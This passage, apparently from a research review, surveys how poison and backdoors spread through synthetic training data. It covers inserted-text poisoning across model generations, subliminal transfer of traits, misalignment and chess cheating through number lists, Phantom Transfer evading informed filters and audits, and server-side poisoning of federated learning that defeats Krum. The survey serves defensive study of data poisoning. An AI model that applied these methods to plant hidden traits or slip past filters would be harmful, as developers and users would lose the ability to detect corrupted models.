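The other way to raise the infection rate is to raise F, so that the teacher emits the poison when nobody has asked about anything related. Liang and colleagues did this by inserting the poisoned text into ordinary answers on unrelated subjects, such as a travel itinerary. The model learns to produce it as part of answering almost anything. Their method chooses places in the answers where the model is likely to repeat the insertion. In one version, another language model writes linking sentences to make it fit. These are the infection rates:

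| Poison | Ordinary poisoning (higher of two methods) | Inserted text (highest result) | With linking sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile remarks about a politician | 0.2% | 85.6% | 23.0% |
| A false value for a constant | 1.1% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| Recommendation of one technology company | 0.06% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

In the 15 backdoor tests, the infection rate rose to between 22% and 67%. The text inserted in those tests describes the trigger and the response, so the synthetic data contains a description of the backdoor instead of examples of it. That description may be enough to teach a student model the backdoor, since Hu and colleagues found that prose planted a backdoor better than transcripts did.

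However, the attack weakened many of the backdoors in the teacher itself. With one backdoor, the teacher refused only 27.5% of the time when the trigger was present, down from 99.5%. Using half of the poisoned samples in the ordinary way restored most of the lost strength, but Liang and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor in the student.

The infection rate also counts samples that would do little harm. In one generated answer, the model gave the false value for the constant but then added that the number is actually the value of a different constant. A person reading the data would surely notice an insult to a politician in the middle of a letter to an estate agent, even with linking sentences before and after it.

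Automatic filters did worse. Liang and colleagues tested one that flags samples with sudden jumps in perplexity. It caught 87% of the poisoned samples when the text was inserted at random, but only 29% when the researchers chose the insertion point carefully and added linking sentences. It also flagged 14% of clean samples. If 2% of a dataset were poisoned using the more careful method, the filter would remove more than 23 clean samples for each poisoned one it caught, and most of the poisoned samples would remain.

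### When poison dies out and when it grows

Developers often train a model on synthetic data and later use that model to generate training data for the next one. Whether poison persists from one model to the next depends on how much of it each model generates and how much of that gets past the filter.

Suppose each generation trains on 10,000 samples and 100 of the first generation's samples are poisoned. Let m be the number of poisoned answers that a model emits for every poisoned sample it trained on, and s the share of those answers that survive filtering. The developer replaces whatever the filter removes with clean samples. Then

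poisoned samples in the next generation = m · s · poisoned samples in this one

The table uses invented values:

| Case | m | s | m · s | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poison, weak filter | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 100 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreading poison, weak filter | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 100 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 384 |
| Spreading poison, better filter | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 |

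Let m be the number of poisoned samples a model emits for each one it was trained on, and s the share that gets past the filter. Poison grows when m · s is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. If the model emits very little poison, a filter can miss most of it and still stop the growth. When m is 2, the filter has to catch more than half. Growth must eventually level off, because there are only 10,000 samples to poison.

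In Liang and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 2% of the training data led to infection rates of 14.5% to 87.8% for the inserted text in the table above, so m was between about 7 and 44. A filter would have to catch 86% to 98% of the poisoned samples to stop the growth. For ordinary backdoors, m was at most about 0.2, so the poison should die out without a filter.

Liang and colleagues tested this over five generations of models, each fine-tuned on data from the one before. The attack success rate fell sharply after the first generation with ordinary poison, but held steady and sometimes rose with inserted text. This is good evidence that inserted text can outlast the model it started in, but the prompts came from the same collections that the attacker had poisoned, and the researchers didn't carefully filter the data between generations. In *VIA*, a 2026 post about the attack, Liang writes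 that poison planted in an open model can spread to every model distilled from it, which is more than the experiments show.

Filtering can increase the poison's share of the data if it removes a larger fraction of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones. For example, if a filter keeps 90% of the poisoned samples but only 60% of the clean ones, a small share of poison grows by almost half. A perplexity filter might have this effect on Chaudhari and colleagues' adverts.

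Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, prove a general version of this for models that train on outputs chosen by users. If users have many outputs to choose from, then

share in the next generation = share in this one · (appeal of this kind of output / average appeal)

An output that users choose twice as often as the average one doubles its share in each round of training. A rival company could exploit this by paying people to pick outputs that real users dislike. Developers often mix in human data to keep these training loops stable. Even then, Wei and Zhang's guarantee that the model will still serve its real users fails when the paid users' preferences conflict with those of real users.

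Biases that nobody planted can also grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that generative models over-represent whatever is most common in their training data, so a student can learn an exaggerated version of its teacher's social biases. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on short biographies of people in 28 professions, then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, five times over. They measured how differently the model recognised men and women in the same profession, with higher scores meaning more bias.

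The score rose unsteadily from 13.2 to 19.4 when the model completed the openings of real biographies. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the score reached 18.8 after two rounds and then fell to 13.5. By then the model did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test, so the lower score is not encouraging. Final scores were 17.9 and 18.9 when each round started from a fresh model and used the previous one only to write the data. The bias therefore passed through the text alone, as the adverts did.

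## Can training data that looks clean carry a hidden trait?

In subliminal learning, the training text shows no sign of the trait, unlike in the spread of adverts and biased biographies. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*.

In one study's main experiment, researchers told a language model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only answers in a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those answers, without the system prompt, and asked the copy about its favourite animal.

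According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), such students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. This control matters because training on numbers alone might change a model's answers, even if the teacher has no favourite.

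Teachers passed on harmful traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another experiment, a teacher trained to write insecure code wrote worked solutions to maths problems, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers and harmless reasoning. This teacher's student became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers didn't. The researchers couldn't reliably detect the traits in the data with language-model classifiers, and they found no sign of them when they read many examples themselves.

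The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model. In the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud and colleagues write that the effect occurs when the base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

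### Why imitation moves a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In outline, the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and a small change d gives the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights become θ₀ + d. For a given input, let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight increases slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd.

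The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between the two outputs. At the start, the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. With learning rate η, the first training step therefore changes the student's weights by

step = η · JᵀJd

The dot product of this step with d shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

d · step = η · dᵀJᵀJd = η · ‖Jd‖²

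The last factor is the squared length of Jd, which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. It stays where it is only if the teacher's change had no effect on the output for that input.

Moving toward the teacher's weights isn't quite the same as picking up the trait. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. When someone asks about animals, it gives "owl" a score of 3a + b, and when someone asks for a number, it returns a + 2b. Three teachers have each raised their owl score by 1, but by changing the weights in different ways. A student of each takes one step, with η = 0.1, to imitate its teacher's number. (These values are invented.)

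| Teacher's change d | Change in teacher's number | Student's step | d · step | Change in student's owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | +0.5 | (0.05, 0.10) | 0.025 | +0.25 |
| (0.4, −0.2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.05, −0.10) | 0.025 | −0.25 |

The student in the top row picks up a preference for owls from numbers alone. Its teacher's change points along the gradient of the owl score, (3, 1), as it would after one training step on that score, so any movement along d raises the student's owl score too. The student in the bottom row also moves toward its teacher, but its owl score falls. Real teachers train for many steps and their total change may not follow the trait's gradient exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real student will pick up the trait.

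### Longer training and different models

The guarantee also covers only the student's first small step. As the student's weights move, J changes, and the algebra may no longer hold. Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) split the student's progress over longer training into one term that is never negative and two that can have either sign. They argue that these two average out over many steps, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

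Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher was trained only on the digit outputs, and the student then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit during training, but it recognised 55.3% of digits on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

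At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the one that would improve its digit reading. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 is perfect alignment. When they removed the shared part from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that many slight pushes in the teacher's direction add up, at least in a network this small.

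If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different Jacobian, so its step is no longer JᵀJd and the step's dot product with d can be negative. Li, Ying and colleagues tested this case in a similar digit experiment and found no transfer. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 75.2% when it shared the teacher's starting weights.

The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between different models, however, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some. They trained thousands of small students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal. They then counted the students that gave this animal a higher probability than any control student did:

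| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't have to start from the same model, but the effect is usually weak when they don't. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's ability to model language.

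Transfer between different models was more common when the student trained on the teacher's logits. In on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this signal is less hidden than it seems, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training objective. Transfer then dropped sharply, and it almost vanished between two Pythia models of different sizes.

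To find the signal in the number lists, they also replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher began a list with each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So in some models, an unusual mix of numbers carries much of the hidden trait.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when the student trains all its weights. Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small Pythia model trained that way, so LoRA can't be essential. Still, the effect seems sensitive to training settings.

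### A backdoor in lists of numbers

To inherit a backdoor, a student has to learn both a behaviour and when to show it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether number lists can carry both. They trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others.

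The teachers then continued 200,000 lists of numbers. Dubiński and colleagues discarded answers that an unmodified model would also have given, and kept the half of the rest most typical of the teacher. This left about 90,000 lists. The students started from the same Qwen model and trained on the teacher's probabilities for only the 29 tokens that can occur in a list of numbers, so they never received a probability for a name or a French word.

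Three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names (ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% by student) and on 0% of prompts with male names or no name. They also did so on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher hadn't trained on, so they had learned something about female names in general.

This is good evidence that a backdoor can pass through data unrelated to its trigger or its behaviour, but the conditions favoured transfer. The researchers kept the answers most typical of the compromised teacher, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. They also limited LoRA to the attention layers in both models, which they say is unrealistic. With LoRA of the same size on all layers, the student answered in French at most 1.0% of the time.

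Transfer through text alone took far more data. Dubiński and colleagues trained another student on 4.5 million lists without the teacher's probabilities. It began answering prompts with female names in French only after about 3.4 million examples. The share of these prompts it answered in French peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. As before, it answered none of the other prompts in French. The researchers tested only one such student and had built its teacher differently, so the fifty-fold difference in data is only a rough guide to how much the teacher's probabilities help.

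Mansurov and colleagues also tried number lists in their refusal experiments and saw almost no transfer without logits. Their students refused 2.1% of the time when the trigger was present, about the same as untouched models. With logits on number prompts, the average was 9.9% and the highest result was 35.0%. The figures above help explain the weak transfer without logits. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 lists, less than a thousandth of what Dubiński and colleagues' student needed before its first French answer. They also trained all the student's weights, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor transfers less well when more weights are trainable. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, 3,000 lists of plain numbers were too few, but a much larger set might still carry the backdoor.

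The same small number of lists did pass on knowledge of a test. After the teacher trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its number lists raised the smallest Qwen student's score on new questions from 50.0% to 56.3%. Lists from a teacher without that training lowered the score from 50.0% to 47.4%.

Dubiński and colleagues found that skills and bad habits can transfer too. They had a teacher that was good at counting letters write 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. The researchers also altered another teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at computer chess. Students trained on the probabilities it produced while generating lists of numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

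*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's internal activations. Dubiński and colleagues fitted the best vector they could find for letter counting, and it reached only 48.8% accuracy. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training data, the vector scored 0% and the student scored 11.1%. A single vector may explain a preference for owls, but it doesn't seem to explain everything a student can inherit.

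### Hidden preferences in ordinary answers

Few developers train a model on lists of random numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to ordinary instructions and answers. They told a teacher, either Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave brief answers to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public collection that De Muri and colleagues also used.

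The researchers removed every answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target. For the United Kingdom, these included "lovely" and "splendid" as well as obvious words such as "British". A language model then rated each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment, and the researchers discarded any answer that scored above zero even once. The remaining data looks like it was made to train a model to give short answers. One example pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary."

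They fine-tuned four student models on this data and asked each 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite president." Students trained on clean short answers almost never named the target, but most of those trained on poisoned answers named it often, even when the teacher came from another company. Data from Gemma 3 also passed the traits to three further models, though unevenly. A Qwen3 student trained on it named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism only 12%, while a Gemma 4 student named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

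The theorem can't explain transfer between models with such different origins. Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn similar associations from human text, so a slight preference in wording points toward the same country or person in all of them. For example, one answer about things people forget for a party lists "bin liners", a British expression. If they are right, the trait is in the meaning of the text, but spread too thinly for anyone to see it in a single example.

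Two findings support this explanation. The attack worked much better with open-ended instructions, which give the teacher more choice of words. It also still worked after paraphrasing, which destroys the signal in ordinary subliminal data, as Hadley and Gultepe note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

### Filters that knew about the attack

Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences applied to the training data. For comparison, they also removed a random tenth of the data. The table shows how often two student models named the target after training on data from Gemma 3. The informed filter was a language model given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. In the paraphrasing defence, another model rewrote every answer.

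| Target | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, informed filter | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 mini, informed filter | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

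The informed filter flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers, roughly the share that such filters flag in clean data. The filter was at a disadvantage because the attacker had already used the same language model to clean the data. A different or stronger model might find more.

Paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half in four of the eight cases, so Draganov and colleagues understate its benefit when they say that even the best defences had only a marginal effect. Still, the students' preferences remained far stronger than those of clean models in nearly every case, so it's fair to conclude that paraphrasing doesn't reliably remove the poison.

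A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison cut the rate for Stalin to 0% in GPT-4.1 mini, but left the other three targets at 34% to 56%. The filters did catch every poisoned sample when the researchers tried them on a dataset with a standard backdoor, in which an odd word serves as the trigger.

### Triggers and audits

Phantom Transfer can also plant a preference that depends on a trigger. Draganov and colleagues had Gemma 3 reword the instructions as an admirer of Reagan and answer them as an admirer of Catholicism, then removed explicit references to both. They mixed 25,000 of these instruction-answer pairs with 25,000 clean ones. Students trained on this mix named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived the informed filter and paraphrasing.

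The trigger was imprecise. Mentioning the United States also made the students name Catholicism more often, though less than mentioning Reagan did. Using Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite worked much worse.

In one audit of the finished models, the researchers asked simple questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong with the answers. When the hidden trait was a preference for Reagan that needed no trigger, GPT-5 flagged all four students in every run, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. It often couldn't identify the problem, and it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of its explanations for any student.

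The same questions were much less effective on the models with a trigger. GPT-5 flagged these models in 0% to 20% of runs, except for the Gemma student, which it flagged in 80%, and it never recognised a backdoor. This is unsurprising, since the questions don't contain the trigger.

Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another at length, did no better. On its ten-point scale for how much attention a model needs, the students without a trigger scored 6.2 to 7.8 in its standard setup, and a clean model scored 6.4. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results.

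Most of these experiments measured only which favourite a model names in a short answer. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president may not promote his policies when someone asks about taxes. The attack also works for only some targets. Draganov and colleagues tried it with 30 famous people on a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. The rate at which the model named the target rose by more than 30 points for six of them, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong, but by 10 points or less for 20 others. The researchers didn't test whether people who read the data would notice anything.

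### Why the percentage matters here

Unless the researchers say otherwise, every example in their poisoned datasets came from the biased teacher. When they mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that their backdoors needed a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, however much clean text was in the training data.

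The trigger probably explains much of the difference. Suppose that a poisoned teacher uses the word "lovely" in 10% of its answers and a clean one in 2% (the numbers are invented). If nothing in the instructions shows which teacher wrote the answer, a student learns the average. With a share p of poisoned examples, it will use the word in

2% + p · 8%

of its answers. At p = 40%, that is 5.2%, whether the dataset has 5,000 examples or 10,000. Every clean example pulls the student back toward 2%.

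If all the poisoned instructions contain a trigger, the student can learn to use "lovely" in 10% of answers when the trigger is present and 2% when it is absent. As with "teacup", clean examples then barely weaken the poison, so its effect depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

How strongly each example shows the behaviour may also matter. Each poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments showed the whole behaviour, a trigger followed by gibberish, while a short answer about party supplies holds at most a faint trace of a preference. Draganov and colleagues' evidence on this point is fairly limited, since it comes from one student model and one target. Their version with a trigger would be a natural test of the explanation, but they report results only for data that was half poisoned.

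An outsider who can slip only a few examples into a large dataset would therefore have little use for Phantom Transfer without a trigger. A compromised teacher that writes all the developer's synthetic data could supply enough poisoned examples. But Draganov and colleagues' attacker also filtered the teacher's answers before anyone trained on them. An attacker who controls only the teacher can't do that, so some of the teacher's answers would probably praise the target openly, and the developer could find them.

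## What happens when a compromised model supplies data to federated learning?

Suppose several hospitals use federated learning to train one model on all their scans. In each round, a server sends its current model to the hospitals, or clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the new weights, which the server combines into the model for the next round. The usual rule, FedAvg, is an average that gives more influence to clients with more data:

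new weight = Σ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the value that client k returns for a weight, nₖ is the number of examples it has, and n is the total. If three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the new value is 0.44.

In the classic attack, the adversary controls a client and returns weights trained on poisoned data. A survey by Li, Lan and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning*, still describes federated backdoors as the work of compromised clients. Averaging makes the attack difficult. If the server picks 10 of 100 equal clients in each round, the attacker's client takes part in about 5 of 50 rounds and supplies only a tenth of the average in each of those. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports that the strength of an attack depends on how much poisoned data reaches the average rather than on the nominal share of malicious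 clients.

### A server that generates its own data

The server can't simply average the clients' weights when their models have different designs. It can use distillation instead. It runs the clients' models on a common set of examples, averages their logits and trains its own model to match. The examples need to resemble the clients' data, which the server isn't allowed to see, so it can use a foundation model to generate them. It can also pretrain its model on the same synthetic data before the first round.

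Google has tried the pretraining step on Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used large language models to filter, rewrite and generate text resembling what people type. They found that pretraining on this text improved next-word accuracy by 19.0% and 22.8% compared with pretraining on a standard public dataset. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) described practical uses of synthetic data in Gboard.

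Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied what happens if the model that writes the data is compromised. Their attack has four stages:

1. The attacker slips an instruction into the server's prompts. It tells the language model to put a trigger in some of the samples and give them the wrong label. For pictures, the language model writes the prompts for an image generator.
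2. The server pretrains its model on this data, so the model has a backdoor before any client has trained.
3. The clients train on their own clean data, which weakens the backdoor.
4. The server merges the clients' models by distillation on the poisoned data, which restores the backdoor. It then sends out the result, and stages 3 and 4 repeat.

The attacker acts only in the first stage. Li, Tang and Ye call this a "one-access" attack in their tutorial. *Assessing Robustness, Privacy, and Fairness in Federated Learning Integrated with Foundation Models* (Li and Wang, 2024) earlier called it "one-access external poisoning".

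Li, Wu and Wang used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E to produce 10,000 samples for each of three tasks. Two were image classification tasks, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100, and the third was sorting AG News items into four topics. In every class except the attacker's target, 20% of the samples contained the trigger and were labeled as the target class. The clients trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, or DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, for 50 rounds.

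For comparison, the researchers ran the classic attack from a client. They enlarged its updates by 300% and added triggered samples to the server's distillation data to help it. These are the attack success rates when all clients used the same model design:

| Task and clients | Clients' data | No attack | Classic attack | Poisoned synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | Evenly split | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
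| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | Uneven | 7.6% | 8.1% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | Evenly split | 2.0% | 40.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | Uneven | 11.3% | 29.4% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | Evenly split | 0.5% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 clients | Evenly split | 0.3% | 63.9% | 87.3% |

With 100 clients, the classic attack had almost no effect, while the attack through synthetic data worked about equally well with many clients or few. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about three points. The results were similar when clients used different model designs. On news items with 10 clients, attack success was somewhat lower, at 71% to 79%.

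### Why clean training doesn't remove the backdoor

In the merging step, the server's model learns partly from the labels in the synthetic data and partly from the clients' averaged outputs:

loss = 0.2 · CE + 0.8 · KL

Triggered samples carry the attacker's label. The clients' outputs on these samples also tend toward that label, because every client started from a model with the backdoor.

A rough calculation shows how this can keep the backdoor alive. Let x be the probability that the server's model gives to the attacker's label on a triggered sample. Suppose that clean local training reduces this to 0.9x (an invented figure), and that the server then trains until its loss is as low as possible. The result is a mixture of the two targets:

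x after the next round = 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.9x = 0.2 + 0.72x

If only the pretraining data is poisoned, the merging step contains no triggered samples, and x simply shrinks by a tenth in each round.

| Where the poison is | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and merging | 95% | 88% | 76% | 72% | 71% |
| Merging only | 0% | 20% | 58% | 69% | 71% |
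| Pretraining only | 95% | 86% | 56% | 33% | 12% |

Li and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients. Attack success stayed above 80% throughout when they poisoned both pretraining and merging. It took 40 rounds to reach that level when they poisoned only merging, and it faded to about 10% when they poisoned only pretraining. The calculation wrongly implies that giving the labels more weight should strengthen the attack. Attack success fell from 85% to 65% when the researchers raised that weight above 0.6, and they don't explain why.

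A backdoor planted only in pretraining can also last. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, poisoned only the pretraining data and merged the clients' models by plain averaging. After 50 rounds, the attack success rate on text was still 94% to nearly 100%. This backdoor may have lasted, while the one on CIFAR-10 faded, because the server did no further distillation on clean samples and because one of the triggers was a rare string that the clients' text would hardly ever contain.

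### Why checks on clients miss it

Most defences in federated learning use robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones. Krum, for example, keeps the update closest to the others. This makes sense if a few malicious clients are trying to move the model in a different direction from the honest ones.

When the poison comes from the server, there is no unusual client to find. Let w₀ be the weights that the server sends out, with the backdoor already in them, and let u₁ and u₂ be the changes that two clients make by training on clean data. The difference between the models they return is

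(w₀ + u₁) − (w₀ + u₂) = u₁ − u₂

Comparing clients with one another can't reveal the backdoor, because every client's model contains it. Even if Krum picks the most typical client, that client's model has the backdoor.

Li and colleagues tested seven defences. The table shows four of them, with 10 clients and evenly split data:

| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success, AG News | Accuracy lost (points) |
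|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | – | 76.1% | – |
| Limit on the size of updates | 72.4% | 3.1 | 71.3% | 2.1 |
| Limit plus random noise | 80.2% | 15.3 | 40.3% | 11.5 |
| Krum | 93.4% | 1.7 | 75.2% | 1.1 |
| Pruning | 84.8% | 0.6 | 37.8% | 0.3 |

The other three defenses also look for unusual updates, and they left attack success on CIFAR-10 at about 93%. Pruning did better on text, probably because it doesn't compare clients. After training, it uses the clients' clean data to find and remove neurons that normal inputs hardly activate. But with uneven text data, it only reduced attack success from 71.0% to 65.7%.

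Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, found much the same weakness in a different setting. They had 25 honest clients fine-tune a language model on question-answering data, after an outsider had poisoned 10% of each client's data. On one dataset with a rare-token trigger, attack success was 98.1% without a defence, 96.8% with Krum and 97.3% with the median of the updates. These defences usually failed when every client had poisoned data, but there were exceptions. On another dataset, for example, Krum cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by writing style from 99.3% to 18.9%.

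Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, proposed a defence that instead limits activations inside the merged model, the numbers that pass between its layers. Triggers such as a pasted patch tend to produce unusually large activations. Bi and Li capped these values and lowered the cap as far as they could without changing the model's outputs on the synthetic data too much. The method didn't need clean data. In 16 tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attack success fell from 82–96% to 2–23%, and accuracy fell by less than five points.

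Bi and Li's defence can stop this attack, but they tested it against only one kind of trigger when the poison came from the server. Classic attacks with other triggers still succeeded up to 41% of the time. An attacker who knew that the defence limits activations might also choose a trigger that causes smaller ones.

### Would anyone notice the poisoned data?

Whoever runs the server could check for the attack by looking at the synthetic data. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, about 1,800 of the 10,000 pictures had a trigger and a wrong label. Someone who checked 20 pictures at random would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one of these. Almost two-thirds of the pictures labelled with the target class would show something else. A person might overlook the trigger, which is a few white pixels in a corner, but would probably notice a horse labelled as an aeroplane.

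Poisoning fewer samples only slightly helps the attacker avoid detection. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) reports that attack success on CIFAR-10 was still about 75% when 5% of the samples in each non-target class were poisoned. A random check of 100 pictures would find at least one of the roughly 450 poisoned ones 99% of the time.

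Automatic checks vary widely in how much poison they catch. Zhao and colleagues tried a filter that looks for words that don't fit their sentence, and it found none of the samples with a rare-token trigger in any of four datasets. Their own method found between 92% and 100% of the poison across all their tests. It calculates how each sample would change the model's weights and groups similar samples together. Poisoned samples all train the model to give the same response, so they tend to fall into one group. The method should be easier to use on synthetic data, which is all in one place, than on data spread over 25 clients. But Zhao and colleagues tested it on ordinary question-answering datasets, so we can only guess whether it would work on a compromised model's output.

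A more natural trigger would be harder to spot. In Li and colleagues' first paper, the trigger for images was a tennis ball, and the poisoned samples showed dogs playing with one, labelled as cats. The attack success rate was 74% to 79% with 100 clients. None of these experiments used poisoned samples with correct labels.

The tennis ball also fits the assumed attack better than the patch. An image generator can draw a tennis ball when a prompt asks for one, but a prompt seems unlikely to make it put the same few white pixels in the same corner every time. The results with patches are good evidence of what poisoned data does to federated learning, but weaker evidence that a tampered instruction could produce such data.

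### Access and fair comparisons

The attacker needs a way to change the server's prompts. He could run the service that connects the server to the language model, or hide the instruction in the chat template of a model the server downloads. If he has broken into the server, he hardly needs this attack, because he could alter the shared model directly.

Li and Wang also suggest that a single malicious client could poison a language model that all the clients query. This is less convincing, because one client's prompt would affect the others only if the service kept the prompt and added it to their queries. The experiments don't test this scenario.

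The comparison with the classic attack also needs care, because the classic attacker controls only one client in 100, while the attacker using synthetic data controls the labels on nearly a fifth of the data that the server uses in every round. It isn't surprising that the synthetic-data attack does better under those conditions. When there are few clients, the classic attack can be just as strong. With 10 clients, it reached 99% to 100% on text in the first paper, about the same as the synthetic-data attack. In Li and colleagues' second paper, with five clients and uneven news data, the classic attack reached 41.9%, compared with 19.8% for the synthetic-data attack.

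The second paper's setup may also have weakened the classic attack. The researchers added triggered samples with correct labels to the synthetic data so that the clients could pass the backdoor to one another. But the clients also pretrained on these samples, which would teach them to ignore the trigger. In one test on film reviews with 50 clients, the model gave the attacker's label to 38.2% of triggered reviews without an attack and to only 0.2% under the classic attack. In the first paper's experiments, which included no such samples, the classic attack reached 65.8% on the same task with 100 clients.

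The large gap is probably real for images. In the first paper, the classic attack reached only 6% to 11% on CIFAR-10, where nothing in the synthetic data counteracted it.

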